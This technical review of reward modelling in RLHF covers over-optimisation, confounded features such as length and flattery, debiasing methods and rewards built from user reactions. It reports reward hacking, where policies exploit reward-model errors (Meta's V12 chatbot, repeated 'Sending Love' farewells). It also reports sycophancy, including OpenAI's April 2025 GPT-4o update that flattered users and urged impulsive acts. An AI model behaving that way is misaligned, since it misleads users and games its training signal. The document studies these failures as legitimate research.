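Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. If p = 1, the limit is about 4.2σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by 24%. A curve of this shape closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

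The proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs had no information about how good the responses were. This is reasonable for a first round of RLHF, but it fails in later rounds because the policy that writes the responses has already learned from earlier ratings.

Over-optimisation also makes it risky to choose a reward model by its accuracy on old comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges that write out their verdicts. In one experiment, a judge with 79.2% accuracy on static data was more useful for training a policy than a later version that was more accurate on that data. The later version may have judged the policy's new answers less well, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

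### The failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues believe they saw over-optimisation in a deployed product. Before each release, they calculated how often the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old version's, both for prompts from users and for prompts from internal testers. The table compares these win rates with the results of the A/B tests.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
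|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

V12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result for engagement depth. Breadth barely changed, while depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). Meta had assigned users at random, so V12 having a less active group of users cannot explain the result.

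Nie and colleagues think that reinforcement learning pushed V12 towards responses on which the reward model was unreliable. They now try to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Their results give this threshold little support, since V11 and V14 exceeded it on user traffic and were among the most successful versions. The gap between V12's two win rates was more unusual, at 27 percentage points, compared with 11 for V14 and less than 6 for every other version. But one clear failure is too few to tell whether such a gap is a reliable warning.

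Even a reward model that predicted annotators' choices perfectly could also diverge from the A/B test, because annotators chose the response they found more engaging, while the test measured how much people used the product. Partly because of V12, Meta decided not to use predicted thumbs-up and similar reactions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, since those predictions had their own biases.

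### Old conversations as prompts

Earlier versions affect training through the prompts as well as the ratings. During reinforcement learning, CharacterFlywheel gives the policy part of a logged conversation and trains it only on the next reply. The chatbot's previous replies in that conversation came from whichever version the user was talking to.

To test whether the age of the prompts matters, Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. Nie and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for these figures.

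The test is good evidence that recent prompts were better for this product, but the reason is unclear. Older conversations may have differed in their topics and characters as well as in the chatbot's replies. Only the prompts used for reinforcement learning varied, so the test does not measure the harm from old ratings.

In a smaller experiment on how a habit can pass from one version to the next, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward model could not reward them directly. The policy still saw emojis in the conversation histories. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

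Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy picked up emojis from the conversation histories and amplified the habit, because language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. This is plausible, but the reward model may also have favoured an enthusiastic tone that tends to come with emojis. Training a second policy on histories without emojis would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If Nie and colleagues are right, hiding a feature from the reward model is not enough to stop it spreading. Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

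### Does repeating the cycle help?

Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of RLHF to test whether over-optimisation shrinks when developers keep collecting new comparisons. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied all the ratings, so the rating criteria could not change. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. The reward models trained on these ratings were much smaller than the gold model. Wolf and colleagues ran almost every experiment eight times with different random seeds.

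Over-optimisation shrank between the first and fourth rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergences, however the researchers combined old and new comparisons. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

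Keeping all the comparisons worked best, and taking a sample from every round was slightly better than using only the newest ones. But by the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had about 4,000 comparisons, while the others had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues think the extra data explains its advantage. In the fairer test, between the two methods with equal amounts of data, the old comparisons did no harm and may have helped a little. They could do harm in a real project if the guidelines had changed since they were collected.

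According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained Llama 3's reward models on all the comparisons it had collected but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimization. This method trains the policy on comparisons without a reward model's scores.

Wolf and colleagues also got the most reliable results when they restarted each round from the original fine-tuned policy. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it often could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a newly trained reward model. CharacterFlywheel similarly restarts each version from Llama 3.1 70B, which may have helped V13 recover from V12's failure.

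New comparisons do not always correct a reward model's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a feedback loop, called alignment collapse, that can make those errors worse. The policy finds poor responses that the reward model overrates and produces more of them. Those responses then make up more of the next training set, and a reward model that cannot represent the true preferences may adapt to them in a way that preserves the error.

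In one simulation, the policy first approached the best possible behaviour and then drifted away from it. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences, and a larger one could substantially improve the outcome. The same study included a test of a correction on a language model with one billion parameters. The correction lowers the scores of responses that the reward model seems to overrate, judging by how its predictions changed when it was last retrained. The corrected policy won 54.6% of its comparisons with the uncorrected one, excluding ties, and 63.2% when the correction could use the simulated rater's true preferences.

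In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, the reward model learned from only the 50 most recent outputs, while the most successful reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiment kept every comparison. This may partly explain why the policy drifted away in one simulation and improved in the other.

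## Can a reward model tell apart features that occur together?

A preference label records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If the old model's accurate answers were nearly always longer, a reward model that rewards length fits the data about as well as one that rewards accuracy. Their scores diverge only when a new policy starts to write long answers that are wrong.

The model that generated the responses determines which features occur together, so assigning raters at random does not prevent this confounding. If that model uses bullet points when an answer has a lot of content, or praises users mostly when they are right, formatting and flattery will accompany quality in the data. According to *Alignment Tampering* (2026), preference training can amplify traits that accompany quality in a model's own outputs.

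Sometimes raters like the feature itself. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen responses are on average slightly longer than rejected ones. That average cannot show whether raters liked the length or the extra information that came with it. If they liked the length, a reward model that favours long answers has learned their preferences correctly, and a developer who removes the effect is overruling the raters.

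### Latent features and latent overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the term *latent features* for the properties of a text that affect its reward. These features are latent because the data contain only the text, so the reward model has to infer them. Some belong to the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, and others to the response, such as its length, its tone or whether it follows the instructions. Prompt features matter because they can change what people want from a response. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a story.

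Two further assumptions allow a reward model to judge texts that nobody has rated. *Latent sufficiency* means that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. *Latent overlap* means that every combination of features had some chance of appearing:

0 < P(Zₓ = z, Z = a, Z′ = b) < 1

Zₓ stands for the prompt's features, and Z and Z′ for those of the two responses. If the two assumptions hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the preference rate for a new pair equals the rate among rated pairs with the same features.

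Without overlap, the data can't show how much each feature contributes to the reward. Suppose the reward is a × accuracy + b × length, and whenever one response scores higher than the other on accuracy, it scores higher on length by the same amount. The difference in reward is then (a + b) times that amount. We can estimate a + b from the data, but not a and b separately, so a reward model that uses only accuracy predicts the same choices as one that uses only length with the same weight.

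Features are rarely perfectly correlated in practice, but the reward model has only a few exceptions to learn from. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of answers that are both complete and succinct, which are uncommon. Latent sufficiency can also fail. A reward model that can detect length but not accuracy will use length as a proxy for accuracy wherever the two go together.

### Truthfulness and instruction-following

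Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback to test the effect of correlation. Each response in the dataset has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label every comparison, so no rater's characteristics could confound the labels.

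The experiment used four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. The sets differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. The reward models received only the texts and the labels, and had to learn the two features from those. One test of each model used new pairs with the same correlation as its training data. The other used only mixed pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better.

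| Correlation in the training data | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of mixed pairs in training | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| Accuracy on pairs like the training data | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on mixed pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The expected shares come from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed features with correlation ρ:

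share of mixed pairs = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Only mixed pairs, in which each response is better on one feature, show how people trade one feature against the other. If one response is better on both, it wins whatever the weights are. At a correlation of 0.9, only about 2,150 of 15,000 training pairs are mixed, compared with 7,500 at zero correlation.

Accuracy on familiar pairs fell by less than 2 points as the correlation rose, while accuracy on mixed pairs fell by almost 7. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would have noticed little of this decline. Mixed pairs are harder even without correlation, because the advantages of the two responses partly cancel out. Accuracy on them was already about 5 points lower in that case, so roughly half of the 10-point gap at a correlation of 0.9 comes from the correlation. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63, close to the value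 in the third column.

The reward models in this experiment were small networks on top of fixed text representations from Llama 3 8B. A developer who fine-tuned the whole language model might get better results on mixed pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard the loss of accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data could solve, because mixed pairs never disappear completely. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), however, builds on a theoretical result that reliance on spurious features, which predict raters' choices without affecting quality, can persist even with unlimited data from the same distribution. The two positions are compatible if they differ over misspecification, that is, whether the model can represent raters' true preferences. Moya and colleagues analyse policies whose implied reward is a weighted sum of features. If true preferences depend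 on quality in a more complicated way, a spurious feature that is correlated with quality can improve the fit however many comparisons there are.

### Raters' aims and the prompts they write

In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar linked prompt features to the raters' aims. The original HH-RLHF data have two parts. In one, people asked for help and judged the answers for helpfulness. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and judged the answers for harmlessness. Nobody judged the answers to the provocations for helpfulness, so the data do not show which of those answers a rater with that aim would have preferred.

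An augmented version of the dataset fills this gap with synthetic labels, so that every pair is labeled under both aims. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used it to build training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the aim matched the type of prompt between 50% and 100% of the time. The two were unrelated at 50% and perfectly correlated at 100%, as in the original data.

All the reward models received the rater's aim as an input but used it differently. The basic model was a single network that took the text and the aim together. The two-head model turned the text into an internal representation without using the aim, then passed it to one of two output layers, or heads, one predicting helpfulness scores and the other harmlessness scores.

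The adversarial model added a third component to the two heads, a small network that tried to guess the rater's aim from the representation. Its training objective was

loss = preference loss − λ × loss of the aim predictor

Training adjusts the aim predictor to reduce its loss and adjusts the representation to increase that loss. The representation should therefore lose information about the type of prompt, which reveals the aim, and keep the features that help predict preferences. The setting λ controls how much weight is given to increasing the aim predictor's loss.

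| Aim matches prompt type in training | Basic, mismatched cases | Two heads, mismatched cases | Adversarial, mismatched cases | Adversarial, matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

The adversarial model was the most accurate on mismatched cases as long as the training data included some of them. At 90%, it beat the two-head model by 2.6 points and the basic model by 3.0. When the features always occurred together in training, all three models scored below 55%, and the adversarial model did worst.

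The reason is that the helpfulness head had then received no labels for provocative prompts. Hiding the prompt type from the head makes it treat a provocation like an ordinary request, but this is a guess about people's preferences, and nothing in the training data could correct it. The adversary may even make the head's predictions worse, because it may remove information that matters to raters. The model would learn which information to keep from a few mismatched examples.

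Judged only on matched cases, the adversarial model seems to improve as the tie gets stronger.

The experiment used known aims and synthetic mismatched labels, so it shows how these models respond to a given amount of overlap but does not measure how much overlap real feedback has. Most real data does not record the rater's aim, so a developer could not train the two heads on it.

### Length, flattery and vagueness in trained reward models

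In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of error in reward models that other developers had trained. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they collected 100 questions and made two answers to each question that differ mainly in that feature (a counterfactual pair).

To make a pair, they had a language model rewrite an answer so that it had more of the feature, then rewrite the result to take the feature out. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so any side effects of rewriting, such as a smoother style, should occur in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better.

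Four open reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list formatting, where both the models and people strongly favoured lists. Flattery was a bigger problem when Bharadwaj and colleagues used general-purpose language models as judges. These judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

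All four reward models had learned from the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of the two answers contained a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The reward models could have learned to favour both features from these imbalances.

However, the disagreement over jargon is large even though the imbalance for jargon is small. This may be partly because Bharadwaj and colleagues counted which version scored higher, not by how much. If two answers differ only in jargon, even a tiny bonus for jargon decides every comparison. The 39.4% therefore shows that reward models often score the wrong version higher when two answers differ only in one of these features, but it doesn't show how often these features outweigh a real difference in quality.

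Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a bias more directly linked to the logging policy. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical a response was of that model compared with the others. The scores from all five reward models they tested correlated with this measure. The correlations were weak on average, at around 0.1, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. A reward model may thus favour or penalise a particular model's style. Fein and colleagues suspect the cause is preference data with many responses from the same few model families, but they did not vary the training data to test this.

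### Changing what the reward model can use

One group of remedies leaves the comparisons as they are and limits which features can influence the score. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add a penalty to the usual loss. For length, they sort responses into bins from short to long and penalise the reward model if the distribution of scores differs between bins:

loss = preference loss + λ × sum over all pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

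Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The developer has to name the feature in advance. The penalty can also remove too much, because if long answers in the data really are better on average, their scores should be higher. Wang and colleagues also tested applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses. They acknowledge in a footnote that a "true" causal relationship here means "the user's belief about what is true".

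*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid naming the feature. The method splits the reward model's representation of a text into two parts, one intended for causal features and one for everything else. Only the first part feeds into the score, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. An adversary tries to predict raters' choices from the second part, and training changes the representation so that the adversary fails. A further term requires that the two parts together can be used to rebuild the original representation, which keeps the method from discarding information.

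To test the method, Yang and colleagues added a meaningless phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to the start of 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training data. In the test data, 30% of each kind had the phrase. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained and tested on clean data. With the split representation, accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The method also improved accuracy from 70.6% to 72.3% on the clean data, and from 59.7% to 62.3% on dialogue datasets the model had not been trained on.

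These results are good, but the objective does not clearly separate causes from correlates. The adversary removes from the second part anything that predicts raters' choices. In biased data, length and stock phrases also predict those choices, so this step favors putting such cues into the part that determines the score. The limit on information counteracts this by penalizing weak or redundant cues. An older method with a similar limit but no split lost 4.0 points in the same test, so the limit may account for much of the benefit.

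The test also left plenty of overlap. If the phrases were added independently, only the chosen response had the phrase in 64% of training pairs. In the other 36%, both responses had it, neither did, or only the rejected one did. More generally, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) explains that several representations can fit the same observations unless further assumptions make the latent features identifiable, so the model may not learn the one the developer wanted.

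Flattery can be hard to separate from justified agreement. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. With this change, the five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues tried to remove this tendency by deleting the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to agreement. The same technique had worked for length, but for agreement it could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without side effects such as less support for correct ones.

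### Adding the missing comparisons

Other remedies create the combinations that the logging policy rarely produced. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) do this for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o mini write about 945,000 variants. Some variants changed a response's length but kept its meaning, while others kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing details.

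Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a short response B. Kim and colleagues replace A with A′, which has the same meaning as A but the length of B. If B now scores higher, they conclude that A had won because of its length, and they add the pair to the training data with B as the winner. They also add pairs in which A beats an equally long but worse version of itself, so that the reward model learns to score responses on content.

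By this test, 47.4% of the comparisons showed length bias. The sample included only pairs in which the longer response had won, so the figure does not apply to preference data in general. Kim and colleagues then retrained a reward model on 412,000 of the new pairs and tested it on comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%.

Guessing would give 50%, so the retrained model no longer favoured long answers but still could not identify which of these answers people liked. Its average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, also stayed near chance, rising from 48.6% to 50.6%. However, a policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter and won 32.6% of its comparisons against a stronger reference model, up from 28.5% with the old reward model. After adjusting for length, its win rate was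 37.2%, up from 19.0%.

| | Factored representation | Counterfactual length pairs |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The information that reaches the score | The comparisons in the training data |
| What the developer must name | Nothing, but the split may put a spurious feature in the wrong part | Length |
| Main assumption | Limiting information removes spurious features before useful ones | A rewrite can change length without changing content |
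| Main result | Loss from a planted phrase cut from 11.4 to 1.7 points | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer raised from 24.9% to 49.3% |

Counterfactual pairs can supply overlap that the original data lack, which a new architecture cannot do, but no rater judged the new pairs. In Kim and colleagues' method, the reward model's choice between A′ and B determines the label, so the model's other errors can carry over into the labels. The method also assumes that content and length can be separated cleanly. If A was better because it explained more, cutting it to B's length may remove the explanation that made it better.

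Bharadwaj and colleagues show that training on assumed labels can make a reward model worse when those labels are wrong. They had a language model add a feature, such as jargon, to rejected answers, and kept the original chosen answer as the winner. Retraining reward models on these pairs reduced their overall disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. In the new pairs, the added feature appeared only in the losing answer, so the reward model learned to penalise it. But people liked lists, and the original reward models already favoured them about as often as people did.

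Ties avoid teaching a penalty. Moya and colleagues add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious feature, and let each response win half the time. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss for such a pair is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is lowest at m = 0, so training pushes the two scores together. Training on a pair that already has equal scores doesn't change the model, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest score differences. In their experiments, this took fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on spurious features by the same amount. Their proofs cover only policies based on a weighted sum of features, and someone still has to decide which differences don't matter.

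In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to name the features that do matter, such as factual accuracy. The language model then writes better and worse versions of answers along each feature. To create ties, they pair two answers with an unrelated question, so that both are equally irrelevant. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%. The developer no longer needs a list of spurious features, but depends on the language model's list of good ones. If raters care about a feature missing from that list, the ties may teach the reward model to ignore it.

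Reward models can also end up biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong solution to a school maths problem and a correct one that was either similar in length or much longer. An older reward model favoured the long correct solutions. The developers of several newer ones had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was long.

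## What goes wrong when users' own reactions are the training data?

Users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a copied paragraph or a continued chat, are easy to collect and come from the people the assistant is meant to serve. But users don't explicitly rate most answers, so a developer who trains on these reactions has to decide how to interpret a missing rating.

### Hearts as a reward

Meta trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got a heart. They labelled a million messages 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, and oversampled the hearts until they made up 10% of the data. Oversampling helps a network learn about a rare event, but it multiplies the odds of a heart by about 110 for every message, so it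 does not change which messages score highest, and a useful answer that drew no reaction still has the same label as a bad one.

The resulting model, P[Love], predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. If only people who like a reply leave one, then

P(heart) = P(user likes the reply) × P(user leaves a heart, given that they like it)

P[Love] depends partly on how readily users leave hearts, which varies, so it doesn't reliably rank replies by how much people like them. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to close a conversation warmly. They seldom gave a heart to a refusal, so P[Love] sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, and Meta relied on a separate safety reward instead.

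P[Love] predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In a randomised test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7% and a larger weight by 28%.

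If the baseline was near 0.1%, a 28% rise means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The training also changed many other replies. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and its helpfulness score fell further as the weight on hearts increased. Over-optimised models repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on that first day, but people who enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, so the figure doesn't show that earning more hearts would keep more users.

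Ratings of single answers are hard to learn from even when everyone rates. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, workers scored individual responses from 1 to 5. A model that used the text and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in scores (R² ≈ 0.05). Some workers may have tended to score high and others low, and few varied their scores within a session. A rater's tendency to score high or low also affects a single thumbs-up, but not the same rater's comparison of two answers.

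### Four biases in Meta's character chatbots

For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues tried to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversations agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But Nie and colleagues also describe four biases they found, without giving figures.

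When a chatbot asks a clarifying question, users tend to save their thumbs-up for the final answer. The question may have made that answer possible, but it gets no rating in the log. A model trained on the log therefore favours a wordy answer over a question.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where replies are full of thanks and good wishes. The model then learns to associate the thumbs-up with this flattery.

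The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the task, without evaluating the reply. This does little harm when a developer ranks several replies to one message, since the task is the same for all of them. It does more harm when the developer compares replies from different conversations, for example by keeping every reply above a fixed score.

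Finally, the models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. A user who has been enjoying a conversation may approve of the next reply whatever it contains. Nie and colleagues call this "confounding context". The mood can be a confounder because it affects both the user's reaction and, since chatbots imitate earlier turns, the reply. The models' input included the conversation history, so they could have adjusted for the mood, but they used it as a shortcut instead.

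After V12 failed, Meta kept predicted thumbs-up and continued chats only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies, and it picks fine-tuning examples from those replies. Picking from a handful of existing replies gives a policy less room to exploit errors than reinforcement learning does, but the policy can still exploit them. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four replies at a time, and roughly 10,000 steps of this produced the repeated farewells.

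### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

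The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

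Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version in A/B tests and seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The A/B tests could not settle this question because they also measured users' reactions. OpenAI lists thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as its usual metrics, so the tests partly checked whether a model trained to earn thumbs-up would earn them. Suppose 1,000 people in each group describe a bad business plan. The old version points out the flaw and gets 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, while the new version praises the plan and gets 50 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Approval rises from 40%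 to 83%. Because the groups were random, the new version did cause the rise. A larger test would measure the rise more precisely, but neither test would show what happened to the businesses.

Randomisation removes confounding, but it does not fix a poor outcome measure. Usage figures revealed V12's failure, but they would be a weak test for sycophancy if people return to a chatbot that flatters them. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

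### Four hidden groups

Some researchers try to correct for missing reactions statistically. In March 2026, Wang, Pan and colleagues proposed *CausalRM*, a method for training reward models on feedback from ordinary users instead of annotators working under controlled conditions. Several of them also developed ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). An unrelated method by Yang and colleagues, also called CausalRM, splits a text's representation into two parts.

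ImplicitRM treats a copy as the result of two hidden events. The user has to be satisfied with the response and also has to be inclined to act on it:

copy = satisfied × acts

Each factor is 0 or 1, which gives four groups of responses, only one of which produces copies. Two small neural networks read the same text and estimate s, the probability that a response satisfies the user, and a, the probability that the user acts. If the user didn't copy the response, the probabilities of the groups are as follows.

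| Group | Probability if not copied | Example with s = 0.6 and a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, acts | 0 | 0% |
| Dissatisfied, acts | (1 − s)a / (1 − sa) | 9.1% |
| Satisfied, does not act | s(1 − a) / (1 − sa) | 54.5% |
| Dissatisfied, does not act | (1 − s)(1 − a) / (1 − sa) | 36.4% |

"Acts" in the second row means the user would have copied a better answer. The denominator is the probability of seeing no copy. In the example, seeing no copy lowers the probability of satisfaction only from 60% to 54.5%, because most satisfied users don't copy. A simpler method that counts every uncopied response as a dislike would lower it to zero.

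Training uses these probabilities as soft labels. Let w be the probability that the user was satisfied, given what the log shows, so that w = 1 for a copied response and w = s(1 − a) / (1 − sa) for any other. The network that estimates satisfaction minimises

loss = −average of [w log s + (1 − w) log(1 − s)]

The network that estimates action has a loss of the same form, but with w replaced by the probability that the user was inclined to act. Each training step computes the group probabilities from the current estimates, holds them fixed, and updates both networks. After training, the satisfaction network serves as the reward model.

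Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known ratings, from which they simulated copies. They compared it with the simple method and 14 others. The table gives R² on test data with the true labels, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every uncopied response counts as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the 14 other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
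| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM's advantage over the simple method was largest when users rarely copied satisfying responses. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when users copied 10% of satisfying responses, but only 0.10 when they copied 90%. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy with seven billion parameters. Its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 83.8% with the simple method, 90.6% with the best alternative and 92.6% with ImplicitRM.

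### What separates satisfaction from action?

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would compute if they knew who was satisfied. The theorem assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities depend on s and a, and s is what the method is supposed to learn.

The log shows only how often people copy a kind of response, which is the product of s, the share of those responses that satisfy the user, and a, the chance that a satisfied user copies. A copy rate of 12% fits s = 0.6 and a = 0.2 as well as it fits s = 0.2 and a = 0.6, and training can't determine which pair is right. If training starts from the first pair, an uncopied response has a 54.5% chance of having satisfied the user, so the average label is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.545 = 0.60 and the estimate of satisfaction stays at 60%. If it starts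 from the second, that chance is 9.1%, so the average label is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.091 = 0.20 and the estimate stays at 20%.

The two networks also have the same design and input, so swapping them would leave the fit unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't determine which one represents satisfaction.

The good test results don't resolve this, because the simulated problem was easier than the real one. Wang and colleagues made satisfied users certain to act and dissatisfied users 50% likely to act, then hid a random share of the copies to make them rarer. Dissatisfied users never copy, so their 50% had no effect on the log. Every satisfying response therefore had the same chance of a recorded copy, whatever its text. Wang and colleagues motivate the method by observing that people copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, and the simulation leaves out this difference.

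If satisfied users are equally likely to copy any text, ranking texts by how often people copy them also ranks them by satisfaction. The simple method's estimates would then be too low overall but could still be in the right order. R² penalises estimates that are too low, so part of ImplicitRM's advantage in the table may come from raising them. Its better safety scores suggest that this correction doesn't explain all of the advantage.

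In one check, Wang and colleagues removed the group of satisfied users who don't act, which makes every uncopied response count as a dislike. The loss for satisfaction is then the same as in the simple method, yet they report R² values of 0.24, 0.45 and 0.68, well above the simple method's 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 in the table. Differences in how they trained the networks may therefore explain some of the gains.

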